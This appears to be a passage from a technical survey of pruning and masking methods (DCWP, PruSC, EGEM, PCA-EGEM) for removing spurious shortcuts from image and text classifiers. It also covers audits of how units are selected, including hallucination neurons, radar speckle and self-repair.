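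Park and colleagues analyse the problem in a linear model. The core feature always equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and each of D spurious features equals the label with probability p. Let π₀ be the probability of keeping the core weight, πᵢ the probability of keeping spurious weight i, and αᵢ the ratio of that weight to the core weight. They prove that the training error is at most

2 exp(−2(π₀ + (2p − 1) Σ αᵢπᵢ)² / (1 + 4 Σ αᵢ²))

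In a test set where the spurious features are random, p is 0.5 and the sum containing πᵢ is zero. Keeping spurious weights therefore lowers the bound on the training error but not on the test error.

The theorem illustrates why a mask might keep the shortcut but doesn't prove that it must, so the experiments with MRM are better evidence. With 15 spurious features, p at 0.99, and all weights equal and kept, the bound on training error is 0.06% and the bound on test error is 194%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. A mask that kept only the core weight would make no errors in training or testing, and it would be as sparse as possible.

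A second theorem suggests a remedy. If a share φ of the training examples have all their spurious features reversed, the factor 2p − 1 becomes 2p(1 − φ) − 1. At φ = 1 − 1/(2p), which is about 47% when p is 0.95, this factor is zero and keeping spurious weights no longer lowers the training bound.

### Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning

DCWP tries to approximate this balance without group labels. Park and colleagues first train a separate network with the loss (1 − P^q)/q, where P is the probability the network gives to the correct class and q lies between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this gives more influence to examples where P is already high, so the network tends to rely more on the shortcut. They then use the images this network misclassifies as a substitute for the minority groups.

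Park and colleagues then learn a mask for the main network on data that repeat these misclassified images many times. A contrastive term in the loss pulls the misclassified images' penultimate-layer activations towards those of other images in the same class. Finally, they fine-tune the surviving weights with the same losses, without resetting them. Resetting them to their starting values, as MRM does, gave a smaller improvement.

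An experiment on coloured digits with 1% minority images separated the effect of the mask from the effect of the repeated images. It used a different optimiser, which lowered the starting accuracy.

| How the weights were trained after the first stage | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 43.1% | 50.3% |
| Misclassified images repeated | 73.2% | 84.8% |
| Misclassified images repeated, contrastive term added | 79.3% | 88.0% |

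The mask helped in every row, by 7 to 12 points. The full method gained 44.9 points over ordinary training, but the method without the mask already gained 36.2. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 47.0% after ordinary training, 67.9% with the new losses alone, and 79.3% with both the losses and the mask. Average accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.9% with the losses alone, and to 94.5% with the mask added.

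The images that stand in for the minority groups don't have to be chosen accurately. On the portraits, only 31% of the selected images belonged to a minority group, and only 31% of the minority images were selected, yet accuracy on those groups rose by 8 points. A network that makes almost no training errors is a larger obstacle, because the user then needs a specially trained network or an earlier version of the original. Someone who receives only the finished classifier may have neither the earlier version nor the means to retrain.

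### PruSC

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) introduces PruSC, a method that doesn't need misclassified images. It relies on the observation that images with the same spurious feature tend to have similar activations in the penultimate layer. PruSC uses k-means to divide the training images into eight clusters based on these activations. On CelebA, 97.3% of images had the gender that was most common in their cluster. If the clusters were unrelated to gender, this would have been about 58%, the share of women in the training images.

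The method then selects about 10% of the training images, with equal numbers from each class. It first takes images from clusters dominated by another class, such as a blond man in a cluster of mostly dark-haired people. It fills the remaining places with equal numbers of images from clusters dominated by their own class and from mixed clusters. This balances the groups only roughly.

To the task loss and the sparsity term, PruSC adds a contrastive loss. For an image with penultimate activations z, it is

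−Σ log [exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (Σ exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ))]

Here z⁺ are images of the same class in other clusters, z⁻ are images in the same cluster, whatever their class, and the outer sum runs over the z⁺. Minimising this loss favours connections that pull images of the same class together across clusters and push images in the same cluster apart. After learning the mask, Le and colleagues fine-tune the remaining weights on the selected images for two to five epochs with the ordinary loss.

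The table gives worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50. The fourth row retrains only the last layer, on PruSC's selected images.

| Method | Group labels used | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 49.7% | 34.4% | 74.9% |
| PruSC | None | 89.7% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| DCWP | None | 73.2% | 45.1% | 66.4% |
| Last layer retrained | None | 67.7% | 48.8% | 75.5% |
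| DFR | Training and validation | 88.3% | 77.7% | 91.5% |

Without group labels, PruSC came close to DFR on ISIC and slightly exceeded it on CelebA, but it achieved less than half of DFR's gain on Waterbirds. DCWP performed worse than ordinary training on the worst group in Waterbirds, perhaps because the images misclassified by an earlier version of the network did not match the minority groups well.

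The clusters may capture more than one shortcut. In a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, PruSC also raised accuracy on a minority group defined by beards from 42.3% to 92.1%, while DFR, balanced only for gender, reached 78.0%. When Le and colleagues replaced the clusters in the contrastive loss with true gender labels, worst-group accuracy by gender was 84.8%, compared with 89.6% for the clusters. But a repair that doesn't target a particular feature can evidently harm a group that nobody is monitoring. When they grouped the test images by age, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.2% to 82.0%.

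On CelebA, removing about 40% to 50% of the weights worked best. Average accuracy hardly changed up to 70%, and beyond that both average and worst-group accuracy dropped. A user without group labels would see only average accuracy, which makes it hard to find the best share to remove for a new dataset.

In their later analysis, Le and colleagues applied PruSC to the ISIC ResNet-18 whose patch units they had also cut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 37% to 73%, compared with 40% after cutting the patch units and 71% after DFR. The mask removed 48% of the model, including 65% of the weights in the last layer.

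PruSC also lowered the average spurious score from 0.40 to 0.18, whereas DFR had hardly changed it. Unlike DFR, PruSC can cut connections in earlier layers and so change what the units respond to. The mask may not be the only cause of the drop, because fine-tuning also changes the units' responses. Units that lost most of their inputs may also have stopped activating, which would lower the average.

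### Masks trained without one group

A mask can also be trained with some images left out of its training data. The sparsity term should then remove connections used only for those images. Csordás and colleagues left out each CIFAR-10 class in turn. Accuracy on the omitted class dropped sharply, while accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. When airplanes were left out, the network tended to label them as birds or ships, which often share their blue background.

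Le and colleagues adapted the experiment to the three groups in the ISIC training set. They froze the ResNet-18 and trained two masks, one without the benign images that lacked a patch and one without the benign images that had a patch. Each mask kept 80% of the network's weights.

| Images left out | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
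| Intact network | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| Benign without a patch | 18% | 99% | 87% | 62% |
| Benign with a patch | 93% | 93% | 49% | 45% |

Leaving out the unpatched benign images reduced accuracy on that group from 92% to 18%. Le and colleagues conclude that the network has a separable component for benign features. Another possible explanation is that the mask kept connections that detect patches, which could reduce the loss because every benign lesion in the remaining images had a patch and no malignant one did. A classifier that relied on patches would classify nearly all unpatched lesions as malignant. This one classified 82% of the unpatched benign lesions and 87% of the unpatched malignant ones as malignant, so it barely distinguished between them. It didn't rely only on patches, though, since it also correctly classified 62% of the malignant lesions with a pasted patch.

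The other mask comes closer to repairing the classifier. Its training images contained no patches, so connections that only detected patches did nothing to reduce the loss. The mask narrowed the accuracy gap between malignant lesions with and without a patch from 20 points to 4, while cutting the patch units had narrowed it by only one point. Accuracy on benign lesions was the same with or without a patch. (The study's text gives 99% for both benign groups, but its chart shows 93%.)

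Masking also lowered accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 57% to 49%, a loss of about 66 of 821 lesions. Le and colleagues infer that the connections carrying information about the patch also carried information about malignancy. Leaving out the patched images raised the malignant share of the training data from 12% to 20%, which should favour that class, so the new class balance can't explain the loss. General damage from pruning is harder to rule out, because Le and colleagues compare their masks only with the intact network. Csordás and colleagues measured such damage by training a control mask on all their images.

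### Finding a subnetwork or training one by deletion

A mask that works may not have uncovered a classifier that was already there. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, and deleting a connection can create a feature detector as well as remove one. Suppose a unit computes

max(0, feet − water)

so that it responds to webbed feet only when there is little water. Deleting its connection to water turns it into a detector of webbed feet on any background, even if the original network had no such unit. Learning a mask is therefore a form of training in which each weight has two possible values, its old one and zero.

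Csordás and colleagues tested whether two functions use separate weights by training a small network to add two pairs of numbers, then learning a mask for the first pair. With the mask, accuracy was 100% on the first pair and 1% on the second. When they inverted the mask, keeping only the weights it had deleted, accuracy was 20% on the first pair and 94% on the second. One could test a shortcut the same way, by checking whether the deleted weights can still sort images by the presence of a patch. The test works only if the two functions share almost no weights, which is unlikely for the patch and the lesion.

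Most of these methods also retrain the weights after masking, so their final accuracy doesn't measure the effect of deletion alone. Le and colleagues separated masking from retraining for PruSC on CelebA, using a ResNet-18 whose worst-group accuracy was initially 48.5%.

| Mask | Fine-tuning on the selected images | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the contrastive loss | None | 43.7% | 89.6% |
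| With the contrastive loss | All surviving weights | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| Without the contrastive loss | All surviving weights | 41.8% | 91.5% |
| None | All weights | 78.9% | 87.9% |
| None | Last layer only | 79.5% | 83.8% |

The mask alone slightly lowered accuracy on the worst group, and nearly all of the gain came during a few epochs of fine-tuning. At most, therefore, PruSC found a subnetwork that brief training could correct, not one that could already classify blond men reliably. The mask may have separated the features but shifted the boundary between the classes, as pruning did in the two-unit example. Refitting only the last layer of the masked network would test this.

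The choice of mask still mattered a great deal. With the same selected images, fine-tuning reached 89.6% after the mask learned with the contrastive loss and 41.8% after the mask learned without it, far below the result with no mask. The mask learned without the loss probably kept the connections for the shortcut and removed ones that the minority group needed, much as pruning for compression can harm minority groups.

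The ISIC mask trained without patched images is better evidence that deletion alone can weaken a shortcut, because Le and colleagues describe no fine-tuning afterward. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) also aims to extract a less biased subnetwork from a normally trained model without retraining it or using balanced data. Its method removes entire neurons or filters, so the smaller network also runs faster on ordinary hardware.

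### What the share removed says about localisation

PruSC removed nearly half of the ISIC network's weights, but the ones that carried the patch shortcut could be a small fraction of those. The sparsity term removes any weight that isn't needed to keep the loss low, including weights unrelated to the shortcut, and the flat average on CelebA suggests that there are many of these. Other weights that carried the shortcut may have survived the mask and changed during fine-tuning.

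The share of weights removed also isn't comparable to the share of units removed. A unit with 512 incoming connections can lose half of them and remain active, so a mask could remove half of a network's weights without removing any units. Masks over whole units would give a more comparable count. *Debiasing surgeon* (2024) describes a method that can mask either weights or neurons. It attaches an extra head that extracts information about the spurious feature from the encoder's output, and adjusts the mask so that the classifier can't use that information. The mask values start soft, and the method repeatedly halves the temperature until they work as well as strict zeros and ones.

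A count of masked units would include units that the classifier didn't need. To find how many carried the shortcut, one could restore the removed units in small batches, without further training, and measure how much the gap between images with and without the feature widens each time. If a few batches brought back most of the gap, the shortcut was concentrated in those units.

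## Pruning against shortcuts nobody has seen

Most of the repairs described so far start from a shortcut that someone has noticed or that shows up in the classifier's mistakes. Linhardt and colleagues' user, introduced at the start, has neither clue. This user has a classifier from a third party and at most a few hundred images of each class, none with the copyright tag that appeared on many horse pictures in training. The classifier labels these images correctly, and the heatmap highlights the horse in every horse picture, but after deployment the classifier labels a cat picture with the tag as a horse.

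Inspecting more heatmaps wouldn't help this user, because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that people can miss a shortcut even with several kinds of explanation. They planted signals such as a text tag or a blurred background, and counted a classifier as flawed if adding the signal to other images produced the associated class more than 85% of the time. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had no warning about the signal couldn't detect the flaw with any of three kinds of explanation. For those with a warning, the only kind that helped was one that measures sensitivity to a concept the user names, and it helped only with visible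 signals.

Linhardt and colleagues' method, Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM), preserves the classifier's behaviour on the approved images and weakens its response to everything else. The user doesn't have to guess what the shortcut is, but the approved images must not contain it.

### From approved explanations to a scaling rule

Explanation methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation divide a prediction's score among the connections of each layer. The share of the connection from unit i to unit j in the next layer has the form

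Rᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼdⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight, and dⱼ measures how much the prediction depends on unit j. Some methods use a function of the weight instead, which leads to the same result.

EGEM replaces each old weight w₀ with the weight w that minimises

E[(awd − aw₀d)²] + λE[(wd)²]

where E is the average over the approved images. The part before the plus sign grows as the new explanation departs from the approved one. The part after it penalises the network's sensitivity to the unit, with a strength set by λ. This penalty doesn't contain a, so it applies even to a unit that is silent on every approved image.

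Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

(w − w₀)E[a²d²] + λwE[d²] = 0

and therefore

w = w₀ · E[a²d²] / (E[a²d²] + λE[d²])

If a and d are independent, E[a²d²] equals E[a²]E[d²], and E[d²] cancels. What remains is the factor

c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

All of a unit's outgoing weights shrink by this factor, c, so the user can multiply the unit's activation by c instead. This soft pruning takes no retraining. In a convolutional layer, the method computes c from each channel's sum over its grid, then scales the whole channel by c. For most such layers, this solution is only approximate.

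The table shows the result for three invented units with λ set to 1.

| Unit's output on the approved images | Mean square activation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on every image | 9 | 90% |
| 3 on one image in 90, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0 on every image | 0 | 0% |

A detector of copyright tags would be in the last row, and EGEM would remove it completely. The unit in the middle row might detect something rare but valid, such as a horse's bridle, and it loses 91% of its output. The rule can't distinguish a rare core feature from a faintly active shortcut, because it depends only on how often and how strongly a unit responds.

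Like the activation contrast, the share that EGEM keeps depends on the arbitrary scale of a unit's activations. If rescaling doubles the activations without changing any prediction, a mean square activation of 1 becomes 4, and the share rises from 50% to 80%.

Explanations play a smaller role in the final rule than the name "explanation-guided" suggests. Once d cancels, they no longer affect how strongly EGEM prunes a unit, and a person's judgement matters only for deciding which images to include. In most of the experiments, Linhardt and colleagues skipped that judgement and treated every correctly classified image without the artifact as approved.

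EGEM resembles the cutting of dormant units against backdoors, but it weakens units gradually and in many layers, and it involves no fine-tuning.

### Pruning along principal components

A polysemantic unit that responds to both horses and copyright tags is active on the approved images, so EGEM keeps it and its response to tags. PCA-EGEM, a variant of the method, therefore prunes directions instead of units. It uses principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions p₁, p₂, … that account for as much as possible of the variation in a layer's activations. With ā as the average activation vector, the method computes

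hₖ = pₖ·(a − ā), cₖ = E[hₖ²] / (E[hₖ²] + λ)

and passes a′ = ā + Σ cₖhₖpₖ to the next layer. Directions in which the approved images vary a lot stay nearly intact, and directions in which they don't vary disappear.

EGEM and PCA-EGEM give different results on the earlier layer with two shared units, where the shortcut raises both units equally and the core feature raises one and lowers the other. Suppose the activations are (1.71, 0.29) on half of the approved images and (0.29, 1.71) on the other half. Both units then have a mean square activation of 1.5, so with λ at 1, EGEM multiplies each by 0.6, which leaves 60% of both the core feature and the shortcut. The variance is 1 along the core direction and 0 along the shortcut's, so PCA-EGEM keeps half of the core feature and none of the shortcut.

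The variant also shrinks activations towards their average, whereas plain EGEM shrinks them towards zero. In the penultimate layer, this leaves each class's average score over the approved images unchanged. That should reduce the risk of pushing a whole class over the decision boundary, as zeroing did in the two-unit bird classifier.

The PCA-EGEM variant prunes heavily when it has few images. The activations of fifty images can vary in at most 49 directions, so in a fully connected layer of 512 units PCA-EGEM removes at least 463 directions completely, whatever the value of λ. Some of these directions probably carry core features that are missing from the sample.

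### Tests with hidden artifacts

Linhardt and colleagues tested both versions on classifiers trained with an artifact, using up to 700 different images per class without the artifact. They measured accuracy on clean test images and on copies with the artifact pasted into every image of every class.

| Task | Network | Artifact and affected class | Share of that class with the artifact in training |
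|---|---|---|---|
| Ten handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small convolutional network | Three pixels in a corner, on 8s | 70% |
| Eight skin diagnoses (ISIC) | VGG-16 | Colour patch, on ordinary moles | 1.5% |
| Carton against crate, envelope or packet | ResNet-50 | Watermark and web address, on cartons | 43.8% |
| Mountain bike against tandem | VGG-16 | Grey frame, on mountain bikes | 2.8% |

For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole network on the same clean images or refitted only its last layer. Refitting the last layer to the correct labels is the counterpart of DFR for a user who has no images from the missing groups. They also devised RGEM, which refits the last layer to reproduce the original network's scores while keeping the weights small.

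On the digits, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy when the three pixels appeared on every image. With either version of EGEM, accuracy with and without the pixels was almost the same. But every other method also stayed within 4% of the original clean accuracy on both sets, so this task provides little evidence about whether pruning is better than refitting.

The methods differed more clearly on the skin images. Only PCA-EGEM gained more than 10 points on patched images, and it kept its accuracy on clean ones. No method removed the patch's influence entirely. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy but left accuracy on patched images almost unchanged. Linhardt and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images without a feature isn't enough to remove the feature from the network. That is plausible, since fine-tuning can't change silent units, as with backdoors. However,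 they fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a thousandth of the rate they had used to train the network, so the weights could hardly have changed.

The comparison with RGEM suggests that PCA-EGEM's advantage comes from reaching earlier layers. RGEM replaces the last layer's weights w₀ with

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σw₀

where Σ is the average of aaᵀ over the approved images and I is the identity matrix. Along each principal direction of Σ, this multiplies the weights by σ/(σ + λ), where σ is the mean square activation in that direction. Apart from the subtraction of the average, that is what PCA-EGEM does in a single layer. The networks' activations fit this account. For the skin images and the mountain bikes, images with and without the artifact differed most clearly in layers close to the input. For the digits they differed most just before the last layer, and there the last-layer methods did well.

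PCA-EGEM was also the most robust method on the carton tasks, except the one that paired cartons with envelopes, where fine-tuning did better on both clean and marked images. On the mountain bike task, no method improved accuracy on framed images. The frame had little effect on the original network, so any gain from weakening that effect was probably offset by damage to useful features. A user couldn't know in advance whether these methods would help.

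Each of these two-class tasks has only 100 test images plus their mirror images, so small differences between methods mean little. Linhardt and colleagues report no control that scales random units or directions by the same amount. They give only overall accuracy for these tasks, which could hide a sharp drop in accuracy on one class.

### Which shortcuts single units can isolate

In a further experiment on digits, Linhardt and colleagues tested four shortcuts, namely the three pixels, blur, a colour shift, and the removal of the lower part of the digit. With 50 images per class, EGEM worked for the three pixels but lowered accuracy for the other three. PCA-EGEM kept accuracy high for all four.

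To find out why, they measured how the shortcut changed a layer's activations on 100 images of the digit 8, using the ratio

‖Δa‖₂ / ‖Δa‖₁

where Δa is the change, the numerator is its ordinary length, and the denominator is the sum of its absolute values. The ratio is 1 if a single unit changes, and 1/√n if n units change equally, so a ratio of 0.1 corresponds to 100 units. It was highest for the localised changes. A mark in a corner may thus be an unusually favourable test for methods that cut single units, and results from such marks may not carry over to shortcuts that alter the whole image.

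### How strongly to prune

One setting, α, controls the strength of pruning in all layers. In layer l of the L layers to be pruned, the method raises λ until the average factor c is at most

τ = 1 − (1 − α)(l − 1)/(L − 1)

With five layers and α at 0.2, the limits are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the first layer stays intact and the last is pruned the most. This schedule may not suit the skin images, because it prunes least in the layers where the patch stands out most.

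Without images that contain the shortcut, the user can't measure how much pruning is enough to stop it from affecting the classifier. Linhardt and colleagues instead choose the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on clean validation images by at most s%, a limit they call slack. They used 5% in the main experiments and recommend between 1% and 5%.

As slack increased, the accuracy gap between clean and marked images first narrowed or stayed small on most tasks. Beyond some point, accuracy fell on both. That point varied between tasks, even between the three carton tasks, which share one network and one artifact. On the digits, PCA-EGEM at 5% slack lost about 4% of accuracy on both kinds of image, while at zero slack it would have removed the shortcut without losing accuracy. Linhardt and colleagues could see this only because they had test images with the artifact, and their recommended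 slack range comes from the same experiments.

Slack also limits only the average loss, so accuracy on one class can still collapse. Measuring each class's accuracy on the clean validation images would reveal this without requiring knowledge of the shortcut.

Linhardt and colleagues repeated the tests with 25, 50, 200 and 500 images per class. Even small samples usually produced large gains on marked images, but accuracy on clean images tended to fall because the samples didn't show all the features the classifier needed. Fine-tuning depended more on sample size. On the digits with the three pixels, it needed more than 200 images per class to reach 90% accuracy, while every other method reached it with 25.

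Adding clean images can also keep a shortcut from being pruned. With only 1% slack, accuracy on marked images fell in the carton tasks as images were added, especially against packets. Linhardt and colleagues suspect that some of the clean images contained features resembling the watermark. Those images would activate the same directions as the watermark, so PCA-EGEM would keep those directions.

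### Portraits and film reviews

In a test on CelebA, Linhardt and colleagues didn't target a particular shortcut. They trained a classifier to recognise blond hair with 93% accuracy, then pruned it with PCA-EGEM using 200 images per class. This time they used explanations to choose the images, keeping only those that the classifier got right and where at least 75% of the heatmap's relevance lay in the area where hair usually is. The slack rule led to an extreme α of 0.01. In a layer with 512 components, an average factor of 0.01 amounts to keeping about five of them.

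Pruning hardly changed overall recall, the share of blond people whom the classifier recognised, but recall rose substantially among men, people with goatees and people wearing neckties, for whom it had been low. Heatmaps showed that shirt and suit collars had counted against "blond" before pruning, and much less so afterwards. The researchers checked this by covering the lower part of each picture with an image of a wall, and the original classifier's recall rose for the same groups. The collars were therefore a real shortcut, which nobody had set out to remove. But where recall rose after pruning, precision (the share of "blond" predictions that are correct) often fell, so the classifier had probably also become more likely to label people in these groups as blond.

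Recall fell for pictures of people wearing hats and for blurry pictures. Hair is hard to see in both, and the original classifier had probably used weaker cues such as lipstick or heavy makeup. Such pictures are rare, so the approved sample probably contained too few of them for PCA-EGEM to preserve these cues. Whether losing the cues is a fault depends on the user's goals, because they are spurious by the definition used here but helped the classifier find blond people it now misses.

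PCA-EGEM also worked in a language model. Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive film reviews in a training set, then trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Afterward, they used 2,000 reviews without the sentence to prune the outputs of the model's attention blocks.

| Test reviews | Original | Pruned |
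|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| With the sentence added to every review | 50.0% | 88.8% |

Pruning restored 92% of the accuracy lost to the planted sentence, but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by 2.3 points. The shortcut depended on how the model splits words. "Unrefined" contains the fragment "fine", which already mattered for judging sentiment, and the shortcut didn't develop without that word. So the method could greatly weaken a shortcut built on a useful feature, although this result comes from one planted sentence in one model.

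### What clean images leave out

EGEM relies on the shortcut being absent from the user's images. This would not hold for a system that Kauffmann and colleagues describe, which detects manufacturing defects and relied partly on fine-grained noise present in all of its images. When they switched to a resizing method that smooths images, the noise disappeared and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. EGEM would have treated the noise as a normal part of every image and kept the system's response to it. Kauffmann and colleagues used explanations to find the problem and fixed it by blurring the input.

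Even when the assumption holds, the user can measure the harm pruning does on clean images but not its benefit. Linhardt and colleagues suggest running the original and pruned classifiers side by side after deployment and checking where their predictions differ. A difference could mean that pruning has removed a shortcut or damaged a rare core feature, and someone would have to look at the image to tell which.

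Another way to look for unseen shortcuts is to generate images that reveal them. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use a generative model to alter an image until the classifier changes its prediction. A teacher, who may be a person, then judges whether the core feature has really changed. If the prediction changes from "cat" to "horse" but the animal looks the same, the altered image is added to the training data with the label "cat". The share of altered validation images that the teacher accepts, called feedback accuracy, measures success when the validation data share the training data's bias. For Linhardt and colleagues' user, though, this method would work only if the generator can produce the shortcut, and a generator trained only on images without copyright tags may never produce one.

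Bender and colleagues argue that explanation-based methods for finding and pruning spurious features haven't yet fulfilled their promise. They compare their own method with projection and reweighting but not with EGEM. Delzer and Bender also leave EGEM out of their 2026 comparison, in which the method based on generated images improved generalisation most consistently. The evidence for EGEM therefore comes almost entirely from the researchers who devised it.

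They suggest that separating features better could reduce the damage, and the *Publication Highlight* from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where they work, also lists sparing useful neurons as the next aim. Principal components follow the variation in the sample and don't necessarily match individual features. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) instead uses explanations to divide a layer's activations into separate groups of directions, and its test cases include the same watermark on cartons. Soft pruning could work in those groups too, but the groups would still come from the available images.

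*Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* applies the same idea to language models. It argues that pruning a model to preserve only its intended tasks tends to remove other abilities, including some that could cause unforeseen failures. It also says that researchers haven't systematically studied compression for this purpose, and cites early results suggesting that fine-tuning can restore what neuron pruning removed.

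## Audits of whether the chosen units are the right ones

If pruning a set of units improves a classifier, pruning different units might have improved it just as much. Few studies of shortcut pruning test this possibility. The closest tests were done on language models and on vision models used for other tasks. They show how a selection can go wrong, but not how often this happens in classifiers that rely on shortcuts.

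### Hallucination neurons in language models

In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a small fraction of a language model's neurons predict and influence hallucination, the production of unsupported answers. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection with Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They asked each question ten times and kept only the questions that the model always or never answered correctly. They then trained a logistic regression on the activity of 348,160 neurons to tell the two kinds of question apart. An L1 penalty set almost all the weights to zero, leaving two to ten neurons in each run.

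With an L1 penalty, the choice between duplicate neurons is arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the regression puts a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it spreads the weight over both.

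Cavus and colleagues tested the neuron selections for Gemma in three ways. They looked for neurons outside the set whose activity correlated above 0.7 with that of a chosen neuron. They repeated the selection on five bootstrap samples, drawn from the training data with replacement, and measured the overlap between selections A and B as |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. They also checked how many of the chosen neurons ranked equally high under an L2 penalty.

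| Questions | Neurons chosen | With a correlated partner outside the set | Overlap between bootstrap selections | Also chosen under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

An overlap of 0.47 means that two selections of ten neurons share about six. The selections for biomedical questions and web searches shared no neurons, yet a regression trained on the web searches still detected hallucinations on the biomedical questions well. Different neurons evidently carried much of the same information, so the chosen neurons were useful for prediction, but others could have worked too.

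For the fourth test, the researchers zeroed the chosen neurons and compared the result with zeroing random neurons from the same layers.

| Model and questions | Intact | Chosen neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, general trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

The significance test compares zeroing the chosen neurons only with the intact model, so it does not establish the paper's conclusion that they have an effect beyond the random baseline. On trivia questions, zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by more than half as much as zeroing the chosen ones. On biomedical questions, it changed accuracy by twice as much as zeroing the chosen ones, in the opposite direction. Zeroing neurons that cause hallucinations should raise accuracy, but zeroing the chosen ones lowered it. This may be partly because the selection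 rule also selects neurons that predict correct answers.

A shortcut could likewise survive pruning through correlated units that the rule left out. Rott Shaham and colleagues' first selection step also used an L1 penalty. In a biased dataset, however, a high correlation doesn't prove that two units are duplicates. A unit for water and a unit for webbed feet are correlated in the Waterbirds training set because the two features usually appear together. Computing the correlations separately within each group would avoid this problem.

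### Selective units in a radar model

The units that respond most to an unwanted feature may have little to do with the harm it does. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* tested this in SARMAE, a vision transformer that sees a quarter of a radar image and reconstructs the rest. Speckle, the grainy noise in radar images, makes the reconstruction worse. The researchers ran the model on clean and noisy versions of the same artificial scenes, then restored some neurons to their clean activations during the noisy run. They measured recovery, the share of the lost reconstruction quality that this regained.

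| Neurons restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 36 that respond selectively to speckle | −2.5% |
| 64 with the highest attribution | 44.7% |
| 64 whose activations speckle changes most | 29.1% |
| 64 at random (three sets) | 0.2% to 5.1% |

The attribution of neuron i is

sᵢ = Σ (aᵢ(clean) − aᵢ(noisy)) · ∂r/∂aᵢ

where r is the reconstruction quality and the sum runs over positions in the image. This is the change in activation multiplied by the gradient, the same combination that estimates how much of a shortcut's effect passes through a unit.

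The last three rows concern the first layer, while the 36 selective neurons are spread over all twelve layers. In a fairer comparison, with equal numbers of neurons in the deeper layers, those chosen by attribution recovered 18.8% and those chosen by selectivity recovered −3.1%. The selective neurons also carried little of the high-attribution neurons' effect. When the researchers restored the 64 high-attribution neurons but held the 36 selective ones at their noisy values, 96.5% of the gain remained.

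This result is a reason for caution about rules such as the neuron spurious score, which choose units by what they respond to. However, the 64 neurons that were best to restore were poor choices for pruning. Holding them at their average clean activation made the noisy reconstructions worse, with a recovery of −34.4%, because they carried information about the scene. Restoration uses the clean image to put the right values back, which pruning can't do.

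The researchers also came close to a pruning test when they trained a linear classifier on the encoder to recognise land cover. Zeroing all 38 speckle-selective neurons, two of which lose their selectivity when parts of the image are hidden, raised average precision on noisy images by 1.2 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 2.0, so the gain could be chance. Selectivity did not predict the effect of restoring neurons, but it is unclear from this experiment whether removing the selective ones helps.

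### Apparent self-repair after a cut

Cutting a unit in an early or middle layer changes the input to every later layer, and later units sometimes seem to make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda attributed it to several mechanisms. One is normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size and so enlarges the remaining activations after a cut. Another is a set of neurons that normally counteract the component that was cut.

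Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the second mechanism accounts for most of what looks like repair. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Instead of simply deleting the core, they varied its signal by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation, at 0 it carries no information about which answer is right, and at −1 it has the activation for the opposite answer. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the correct answer was close to a straight line,

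E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is what the component contributes without the core's signal and γ is how strongly it depends on that signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these it was negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others to within about 9% of their range. A backup that switched on only once the core failed would have produced a bend instead.

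A component with a negative slope, or counterweight, opposes the core in the intact model and stops opposing it when the core is cut. Suppose a water unit adds 3.0 to the score for "waterbird", while a later unit that reads it subtracts 1.2, for a combined increase of 1.8. Cutting the water unit lowers the score by only 1.8 because the later unit also stops subtracting. Water then no longer affects the score, even though the later unit seems to have replaced 1.2 of the loss. The later unit also responds to water, so it could rank high by activation contrast, but cutting it instead would raise the influence of water from 1.8 to 3.0.

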